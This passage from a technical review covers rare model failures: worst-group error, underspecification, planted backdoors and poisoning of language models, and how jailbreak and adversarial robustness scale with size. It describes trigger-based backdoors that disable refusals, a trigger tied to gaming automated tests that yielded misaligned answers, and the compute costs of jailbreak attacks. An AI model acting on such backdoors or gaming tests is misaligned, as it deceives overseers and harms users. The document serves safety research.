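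Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. In the hair task, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%. In the bird task, a model with 90 features reached 26.6%, and no model that fitted every training example got below 42.4%. The large models made no mistakes on the training examples from rare groups, so they had apparently memorized those examples without learning what the examples had in common.

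Such a failure hardly affects a model's average error. If the model misclassifies 60% of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the pictures, those mistakes add only half a percentage point.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect by how much each solution has to memorize. They created a dataset of 3,000 examples with a noisy but valid feature and a much more precise misleading one, which pointed the wrong way in 10% of cases. A rule based on the misleading feature must memorize those 300 examples. The best rule based on the valid feature still gets about 16% of the examples wrong, by direct calculation, so it must memorize about 480. A training method biased toward less memorization will therefore use the misleading feature. If that feature pointed the wrong way half the time, the rule based on it would have to memorize 1,500 examples, and training would favor the valid feature instead. In the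 experiments, balancing the groups made larger models better on the worst group.

They also proved a version of this for linear classifiers. As in benign overfitting, the model memorizes individual examples in many weak directions. Each memorized example lengthens the weight vector, so the minimum-norm classifier follows a rule with few exceptions. In their theorem, the exceptions are at most one example in 2,001. With enough weak directions, the error on the worst group is at least two thirds, whereas a classifier that has no weak directions and gives the rare examples more weight can keep that error below one quarter. The same weighting does not help the larger classifier, because once it can fit every example, the example weights no longer affect which solution it approaches.

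Discarding data worked better. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of the celebrity pictures. A large network trained on those pictures still had a worst-group error of only 15.1%.

Later studies found that larger models can also help. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained models without giving extra weight to the rare groups, as a developer who doesn't know the groups would have to. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of the main comparisons. Among models pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on the bird task and on MultiNLI, a language task. On the bird task, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network cut the worst-group error by about 18%. These results are consistent with the original experiments, because Sagawa and colleagues found that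 models of every size did badly on the worst group without weighting.

*AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining improved both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but left the gap between the two unchanged.

The most detailed of these studies is LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters and compared several ways of balancing the classes (the labels, not the hidden groups). With a suitable method, increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12% in models that fitted the training data exactly and by up to 40% in models that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing size either made no difference or lowered it. The right method depended on which class contained the rare group. Discarding examples from the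 larger class helped in the hair task, where the rare group belonged to the smaller class. It hurt in the bird task because it removed some of the few landbirds pictured over water.

LaBonte and colleagues also found that two common balancing methods became harmful during long training runs, probably because the model was trained repeatedly on the same few rare examples and memorized them.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, but newer ones still have the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares models that differ only in size. The larger ones were on average 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2% less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars, a dataset with misleading backgrounds and objects. The amount and selection of training data predicted robustness better than model size did. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15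 large vision-language models on 124 kinds of misleading clue and found that even the best models often relied on these clues.

So a larger model may do better or worse on a rare group, depending on pretraining, balancing and the data. These experiments are informative because the researchers knew which groups to measure. A developer would need to know this too, because the average would hide results for any group that nobody has thought to label.

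### The same test score, different failures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether models with the same average error fail in the same places. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

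"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Mean accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated pictures, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

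The copies also made different mistakes. Two of them gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary test pictures and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. A larger model that had first trained on 300 million other pictures was more accurate, but its copies still gave different answers on 6% of the ordinary pictures and 25% of the ObjectNet pictures.

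D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in other applications:

- Ten models that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.
- They fine-tuned a language model, BERT, to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely its associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across training runs, although accuracy barely changed.

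One of their examples connects directly to benign overfitting theory. They analyzed random features models that use the minimum-norm interpolator, where the seed determines the random first layer. Two models with different seeds have practically the same average error, but a small shift of all the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, roughly triples that model's error and hardly affects the other's. One therefore cannot tell from the standard risk which direction a given model is vulnerable in.

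Although the models vary between seeds, they also share failures. Pixelation reduced the average copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, far more than the differences between copies. A developer can use disagreement between copies to detect unusual inputs, but this method misses inputs on which all the copies make the same mistake.

Fifty copies are also too few to reliably find a rare kind of bad model. If one training run in a thousand produced a serious defect, the chance of seeing it in 50 runs would be about 5%. The stress tests measure average accuracy on altered or unusual inputs, so they could miss a severe failure on a tiny fraction of those inputs.

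More recent work has mainly built this variation into methods for comparing models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical model of medical imaging studies. In its simulations, this raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one method is better than another.

### Planted failures

A severe failure that almost never occurs is hard to study directly, so researchers can plant one as a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Because they know the trigger, they can add it to measure the failure and leave it out to measure ordinary performance.

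Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. A small number of the training documents associated a trigger with meaningless output.

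At every model size, 250 such documents were enough to plant the behavior, while 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously tended to describe such attacks by that percentage, which had suggested that larger training sets offer more protection. The models still wrote normal text when the trigger was absent.

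Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a more harmful case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. The number of planted examples largely determined whether this backdoor worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused dangerous requests, and its scores on standard tests were close to those of a model without the backdoor.

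The worked linear example helps explain both findings. Suppose every input gets one more coordinate, which is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,000 training examples, 20 contain the trigger, and someone has raised their labels by 10. The minimum-norm rule treats the new coordinate much as it treats the strong direction, with the weak directions again acting as a ridge penalty of 10. When the trigger is present, it adds about

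$$10 \times \frac{20}{20+10} \approx 6.7$$

to the prediction. On ordinary inputs, the standard risk rises only from 0.002 to about 0.0025. More clean examples would barely affect the 6.7, because their trigger coordinate is 0 and they carry no information about its weight.

Unlike ordinary label noise, the planted errors share a feature, so their effects add up whenever that feature appears. The benign overfitting theorems do not cover this case because they assume training examples and new inputs come from the same distribution. If 2% of new inputs also contained the trigger, the standard risk would be about 0.9 and the failure would be obvious.

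### When clean data strengthen a trigger

Clean data can make a planted behavior stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which planted examples had little effect by themselves but created a backdoor when mixed with similar, harmless examples that lacked the trigger.

Their simplest experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The planted examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7. The researchers tested whether the patch would also make the network label 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although those digits never had the patch in training. With 500 planted examples, the network called 9.8% of those digits a 7 when the patch was present. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made this mistake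 when the patch was absent.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

| Planted behavior | Trigger present, planted examples only | Trigger present, with clean examples | Trigger absent, with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

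In the last row, the trigger was an instruction to do whatever would pass an automated test, and the planted examples showed the model gaming such tests. The "misaligned answers" were harmful or hostile responses to unrelated questions, which the model gave 4.3% of the time before this training. The total number of examples was the same in each training set, so the mixture that produced 15.7% contained only a fifth as many planted examples as the set that produced 6.7%.

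Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression. If all the training examples contain the trigger, the model cannot tell whether the behavior goes with the trigger or with the kind of task. The penalty on the weights favors the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not call for the behavior, leaving the trigger as the explanation. In their model, the share of the behavior that carries over to a new prompt with the trigger is

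$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, $q$ measures how similar their tasks are, and $a$ and $c$ represent the penalties on the task and the trigger. With 5,000 planted examples and the constants that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$), $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

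As $n_c$ grows, the last term vanishes and only the number of planted examples matters. This may be why Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made so little difference, since ordinary text already provides plenty of contrast. However, the formula does not predict the result of one experiment, in which a large enough number of planted examples worked without any clean data. Unrelated clean data usually had a weaker effect or none. The results come from small models, and nearly all the language-model experiments trained only a small set of added weights.

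A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may find nothing wrong, because the failure can depend on combining that data with harmless data.

### Triggers that no feasible test can find

Finding a backdoor in a finished model can be even harder. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a malicious developer can produce a backdoored version of any classifier. Someone with a secret key can slightly change an input to get the output they want. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ by testing their answers.

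For one training method based on random features, they proved that even inspecting the model's weights and training data does not help, under the further assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Neither theorem implies that all backdoors are undetectable, and a trigger that researchers plant through ordinary training data may be much easier to find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) also proves that it is possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns.

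According to the theorem, the two versions have practically the same average error on any inputs that a tester could feasibly generate, yet one of them fails whenever the holder of the key wants it to. A bound on average error therefore cannot distinguish them, however small the bound is.

### What a planted failure leaves unknown

Planted failures, or backdoors, show most directly that a model can perform well on average and still have a severe rare failure. In the other experiments, the failures were often fairly common, or researchers had to infer them from a lower average on some group or altered dataset. With a backdoor, researchers can measure both the average performance and the failure in the same model. They also know that the trigger causes the failure, because the failure disappears when they remove the trigger.

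But these experiments can't show how often such failures arise when nobody plants them. The researchers chose the behavior, the trigger and the number of examples, and adjusted them until the behavior appeared or clearly didn't. For such a failure to arise by chance, ordinary training data would need to contain enough examples that share an unusual feature and teach the same harmful response. Souly and colleagues showed that their largest models could learn a pattern from 250 documents, roughly one in every 600,000 in the training data. Estimating how many harmful patterns of this kind occur naturally would require studying natural data or models that nobody has tampered with.

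A trigger could plausibly arise by accident. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of those has an unwanted trait, its specialty could become the trigger, and the outputs of the others would serve as the clean examples. Instructions that developers add to training examples to contain bad behavior could also become triggers, as the instruction about passing tests did in their experiment. Neither possibility comes with an estimate of how often it happens.

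Even for a known backdoor, the experiments measure only how often the model misbehaves when the trigger is present. How often the trigger appears depends on the users, and an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training given to a commercial model. In their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors.

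## Studies of how robustness changes with model size

Researchers have measured how well models of different sizes perform on corrupted, unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs. These studies bear on whether failures that nobody planted become rarer as models grow, which experiments with planted backdoors cannot show. The models are much closer to the ones people use than the models in the theorems are. But most of their training does not interpolate the data, so the measurements are at best indirect tests of benign overfitting theory.

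### Where interpolation still happens

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of which it sees only once. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an influential 2022 study of language-model scaling made a single pass through nearly all its sources, but about three passes through Wikipedia.

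Today's models are also too small to fit their training data exactly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens. A version with 14 billion 16-bit parameters can store at most 224 billion bits, or about 0.012 bits per token. To fit the text exactly, it would have to store everything it could not predict, which is more than one bit per token. Such a model can memorize passages that recur often, but not the whole collection.

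Fine-tuning is different, because the datasets are small. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20,000 examples, each with one of two labels. The labels contain at most 20,000 bits, and even the smallest model had 7.6 million parameters. All the models therefore had the capacity to fit the labels exactly, though three passes with small training steps may not have been enough to do so. Developers often stop sooner. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that a single pass worked best for reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can improve them. The theory is therefore most relevant to long fine-tuning runs on small datasets, like those in which LaBonte and colleagues reached an exact fit.

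Large models can also be vulnerable to attack for reasons unrelated to memorized noise. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks that represent more features than they have internal dimensions. The features cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another. For example, if three features share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, fully activating one lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can choose a combination of features whose interference adds up.

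In the simplest task that Stevinson and colleagues used, the inputs determined the labels exactly, so there was no noise to memorize, but the networks were still vulnerable. The input changes that fooled the networks pointed in almost the direction that the geometry predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. They conclude that this kind of crowding is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. A large model's vulnerability to attack therefore doesn't show whether memorized noise is the cause.

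### Corruptions and shifts in images

The most favorable figure for larger models comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared 36 image models that had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures and recorded the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the change. Their fit, in percent, is

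$$\text{attack success} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{number of parameters}).$$

Ten times as many parameters thus go with a rate 13.4 percentage points lower.

Most of these "attacks" are corruptions. The average gives equal weight to six categories: random changes in color and brightness, two families of geometric masks laid over the image, manipulations with added objects, a standard set of image corruptions, and a collection of artistic renditions, which is the only natural shift. None of the changes uses the model's gradients, a limitation that Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked linear example, a random change had to be about a thousand times as long as a deliberate one to do the same damage, so a model could do very well on all six categories and still be easy to attack.

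The fit also gives only a rough estimate for any single model. For Swinv2-L, which has 198 million parameters, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 30%, but the actual rate was 16.8%. That difference is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in size. The formula also implies a rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters and a negative rate, which is impossible, beyond that.

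Larger models had usually trained on more images (the correlation was 0.59 on logarithmic scales). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. But the number of images is a poor measure of the data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models from another family came close to that rate after training on about 155 times as many images. Within the DINOv2 family, where every model used the same images, larger models had lower rates.

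Six people also classified pictures with one of the masks. Even at the strongest setting, they were right more than 93% of the time, while the best models were right about 87% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 did much worse, but fine-tuning it on masked pictures brought it close to human accuracy without adding parameters. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colors.

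### Natural shifts in text

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied models that find documents relevant to a search query. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 million to 87 million parameters on web searches, then tested them on 18 English collections from other fields and tasks. Error on the new collections fell smoothly as the models grew, following

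$$L = \left(\frac{M}{\text{parameters}}\right)^{\mu} + \delta,$$

where $M$, $\mu$ and $\delta$ are fitted constants. However, it fell more slowly than error on ordinary searches. Tripuraneni and colleagues' theorem predicts the opposite for random features models.

The constant $\delta$ is the error that would remain however large the model became. In the Chinese version of the experiment, $\delta$ was 0.96 on the new collections and 0.07 on ordinary searches. Liu and colleagues suspect that the new collections are labeled inconsistently, so part of the 0.96 may come from the test rather than the model.

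They also varied the amount of training data from a single source, between 30,000 and 480,000 examples. More data helped with the shift more than with ordinary searches, while a larger model mainly helped with ordinary searches. Zimmerli and colleagues found that size mattered far more than data, but they compared models from different developers with very different datasets. The controlled comparison is more convincing here, although its models are tiny. Liu and colleagues' forecast for a model with 175 billion parameters deserves little confidence, because that is about 2,000 times the size of the largest model they trained.

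*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger range of sizes and tests language models on small, controlled changes in wording. One comparison covers three versions of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often a change in wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one.

| Change to the problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
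|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capitalization | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Singaporean English | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of 13 changes | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

The larger models were clearly better at handling superficial changes, and nearly all of that gain came between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Spelling changes became almost harmless, but negation remained a problem. The fall from 22% to 18% for negation could be chance, because each row except the last is based on about 100 problems, which gives the 18% a standard error of about 4 points.

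Many of the negations change the correct answer. If a problem now says that a farmer does not sell three of the eggs, a model that gives the familiar answer is wrong. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret these errors as effects of memorization. Two models that reason at length before answering, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, had rates of 7% and 9% on the same negated problems, so the kind of training seems to matter more than size beyond 70 billion parameters. That advantage did not carry over to following written instructions, where negation affected 22% to 24% of results for all five models tested, including both reasoning models. (All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.)

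### Attacks on image classifiers

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how adversarial training improves with scale on CIFAR-10, where an attacker may change each pixel by about 3% of its range. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the error to a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

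where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms vanish and $E$ remains. With good synthetic pictures, the most efficient use of extra compute enlarges the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate, so a larger network on the same data wastes part of the effort.

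The study's best network classified 74% of the attacked pictures correctly, 3 points more than the previous record. The best accuracy on unaltered pictures is close to 100%. The fits predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the number used to train the study's best network (somewhat more than $10^{21}$).

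In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. The attack had changed about a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. A classifier marked wrong on such a picture may have given the right answer, so a measured robustness below 100% is partly an error in the test. The best network is still 16 points below the predicted ceiling.

The networks used for these fits were trained on each picture about once, so robust overfitting could not occur, and the law of robustness does not apply to them either. Yet all of them failed on roughly a quarter or more of the attacked pictures, so preventing a network from memorizing its training data is evidently not enough to make it robust.

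### Attacks on language models

Howe and colleagues made the broadest comparison for language models. They fine-tuned ten Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (up to 14 billion) on classification tasks, and measured the share of correctly classified texts that an attack could make the models misclassify. All the Pythia models had the same initial training data, which removes one of the main difficulties in the image comparison.

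Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, attack success fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. In spam detection, attack success rose as the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no difference in comparing the lengths of two words. For the Qwen2.5 models, larger size gave some benefit on two of four tasks.

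Robustness improved steadily with model size in only one test, which used chat models that had already had safety training. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 were harder to manipulate into answering harmful questions. But attack success counts only the questions a model refused before any attack, so the different sizes faced different sets of questions. The smallest version initially refused only 56% of the harmful questions, while the largest refused 98%. Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently.

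Their experiments with adversarial training support this. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, and they were often more robust to kinds of attack they had not trained on. However, each example takes more compute to process in a larger model, and the smaller models were more efficient in total compute.

Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's costs with the defender's. Let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a log-log plot their relationship for spam detection is roughly a straight line, so

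$$A \propto D^{s}.$$

For every model size, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled training compute would only double the compute the attacker needs. When both sides increase their compute at the same rate, the attacker gains. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models. Howe and colleagues think it could eventually disappear if that trend continues, but none of their models reached that point.

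*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on these results from the research organization FAR.AI, shows that the logarithm of the odds of an attack's success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the attacker's compute. Larger models usually start lower, and their lines are less steep.

A straight line on this scale means that the success rate keeps rising with more compute, so a failure that looks rare at one level of compute can be common at a higher one. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of success, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 3% of the time with ten times the compute, and 45% of the time with 10,000 times the compute.

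### How much an attack costs

An attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts ignores how much compute each attempt takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured that compute. They tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests, using several attacks that need very different amounts of compute. Of the two attacks in the table, only the one that uses more compute needs access to the model's weights. The table gives compute in trillions of operations.

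| Parameters | Expensive attack: compute for 50% success | Success after ten steps | Cheap attack: compute for 50% success | Success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute-heavy attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, and the lighter attack needed 2.8 times as much. Nearly all the compute in the heavier attack goes into running the target model, and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each step therefore takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the larger model is no harder to fool, so extra resistance accounts for only a factor of about 1.3. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that size helped. They fell from 99% to 73% for the heavier attack, but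 only to 94% for the lighter one.

An attacker may also save resources by developing an attack on a small model and using it on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks developed on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to a newer model with 8 billion parameters. That rate soon leveled off, which limited the usefulness of this approach.

Training affected robustness more than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training. The low-compute attack succeeded on every request to the base model. Its success rate was 50% after the first stage of instruction training, 67% after the next and 90% after the last. In another pair of models, one attack rewrote requests in ordinary language, and extra safety training lowered its success rate from 98% to 75%. The same training raised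 the success rate of the high-compute attack from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used only ordinary-language attacks.

### Reward models

Robustness matters especially for reward models, because training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. An answer that wrongly gets a high score may be extremely rare in ordinary text, but once the language model produces it, training will make it more common.

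Tamber and colleagues compared three strong reward models from one family, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of manipulation succeeded more often against larger models. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results are evidence against the idea that larger or more accurate models are automatically more robust.

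They also trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on several kinds of manipulated text. Before this training, an attacker allowed up to 512 small edits could make a bad answer outscore a good one in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on which of three kinds of edit was used. Afterward, the rates were 63%, 65% and 97%. For the third kind, the average number of edits needed rose from 49 to 83, so attacks took more effort but were hardly less likely to succeed. In a separate test on a model that ranks search results, giving the attacker a smaller search budget made the benefit of training look much greater than it was.

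Adversarially training the reward model was still useful. A language model that learned from that reward model drifted less from its starting point, and an AI judge preferred its answers slightly more often (about 46% to 42%, with the rest tied).

### "Bigger Is Safer"

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a theoretical case for larger models. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Suppose the tasks in use differ from the expected ones by a distance of at most $\rho$. Their bound on the additional error is

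$$C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + \frac{\rho^2}{2\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $N$ the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ the size of the vectors that the model uses to compare parts of the prompt. They conclude that the shift a model can tolerate grows like $\sqrt m$, so that quadrupling $m$ doubles it.

The theorem covers a model with a single layer of simplified attention, perfectly trained on linear regression tasks with Gaussian data. This model performs ridge regression on the examples in its prompt, so it does not interpolate them, and the result is not about benign overfitting.

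A more serious problem is that the ridge formula does not contain $m$. Models of different sizes that compute it make identical predictions, and so identical errors under any shift. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from a separate assumption about how the sensitivity of predictions varies with model size. Zhang and colleagues checked their main derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but a correct derivation doesn't justify that assumption.

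Even with the assumption, the growth has a limit, because the second term of the bound doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. With 16 examples and a tolerated increase in error of 0.5, the bound never covers a shift larger than 2, however large the model is.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real language models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt in which some of the examples had wrong labels, and measured the largest share of wrong labels at which the model was still right at least 70% of the time. With eight examples, this share was 0.44 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 with 1.5 billion and 0.59 with 3 billion. But in a test with four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one (0.60 versus 0.57). They point out that the smaller model has more layers.

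The figures above 0.5 are hard to interpret. The experiment made at most half of the labels wrong, so these figures are presumably extrapolations. Also, if most of the labels in a two-label task are wrong, a model that learned from them would give the opposite answers, so a model that still answers correctly must be relying on what it already knew.

Across the 21 models, this tolerance had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on prompts without wrong labels. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, since a model with less than 70% accuracy on those prompts has a tolerance of zero. The experiment therefore can't separate robustness from general competence.

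### What else changes with size

General competence complicates most of these comparisons, because attack success rates are usually calculated only on inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. Suppose a small model classifies 60 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack changes 30 of those answers, while a large model classifies 95 correctly and the attack changes 38. The attack success rate is 50% for the small model and 40% for the large one, even though the attack caused more new mistakes in the large one. The large model still makes fewer mistakes in total, 43 against 70. Which figure to use depends on whether the question is how reliable the model is under attack or how much harm an attacker can add.

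Howe and colleagues' spam results are useful partly because the models were almost equally accurate on unaltered messages. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of them correctly and the largest 99%, yet attack success did not fall steadily with size. The models also shared the same initial training data. Studies that compare finished products from different developers show larger and smoother gains in robustness with size, but those products also differ in many other ways.

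None of these studies independently varies model size and how much noise the model fits. A direct test of the theory would be to fine-tune models of several sizes on the same data, with a known share of wrong labels, and compare runs that fit every label with runs that stop earlier. Rice and colleagues came closest, by varying both the width of image classifiers and the length of their adversarial training.

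### Average success and the worst input

Let $c(x)$ be the compute an attacker needs to make a model fail on request $x$. The attack success rate at a budget $C$ is then

$$P\big(c(x)\le C\big),$$

the share of requests that the attacker can afford to break. The compute for 50% success is roughly the median of $c(x)$. Someone who wants an answer to one particular request has to pay the cost of that request, and someone who would be satisfied with any harmful answer has to pay only the smallest cost on the list. A larger model can have a median 20 times as high while its smallest cost stays the same, for example because it answers one dangerous request without any attack at all.

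In a safety-trained model with 4 billion parameters, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed for 50% success differed by a factor of about five between categories of harm. Harassment took the most compute and cybercrime the least. Safety training had raised the average compute needed for the low-compute attack, but three categories, including some of the most dangerous, had become easier to exploit per unit of compute: cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Their measure also counts every success equally, whether the output is a rude message or instructions for a weapon.

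All these figures are upper estimates of the effort an attack needs, because a better attack could need less. A failed attack shows only that one search method found nothing with the effort allowed. The researchers also test far fewer requests than users send. If one request in a million produces a disastrous answer, a random sample of 200 requests has about a 0.02% chance of including such a request.

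## Forecasts and records of rare failures in language models

Suppose a developer tests a language model on $N$ requests, picked at random from the kind it will receive in use, and sees no failure. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such requests, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. This drops to 5% when $pN$ reaches about 3. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

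$$p \le \frac{3}{N}.$$

A model that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail as many as 3,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one failure per billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

This bound holds for any model, whether or not it interpolates its training data, and it doesn't need a low average error, as the argument from Markov's inequality does. It requires the tests to be drawn independently from the distribution of requests the model receives in use. It also doesn't use information about how close the model came to failing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a failure is much rarer than one in $N$, the tests almost always find nothing, so they can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

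### Measuring near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request once might almost always refuse it, or it might comply one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this difference and use it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. For each test query $x$, they estimate the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behavior. If the behavior is producing one specific sentence, they can calculate $p(x)$ directly from the model's probabilities for each word. For a broader behavior, they have to sample many answers to the same query and count how many show it.

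They then convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\log\big(-\log p(x)\big),$$

which rises as $p(x)$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\log n + b)/a$.

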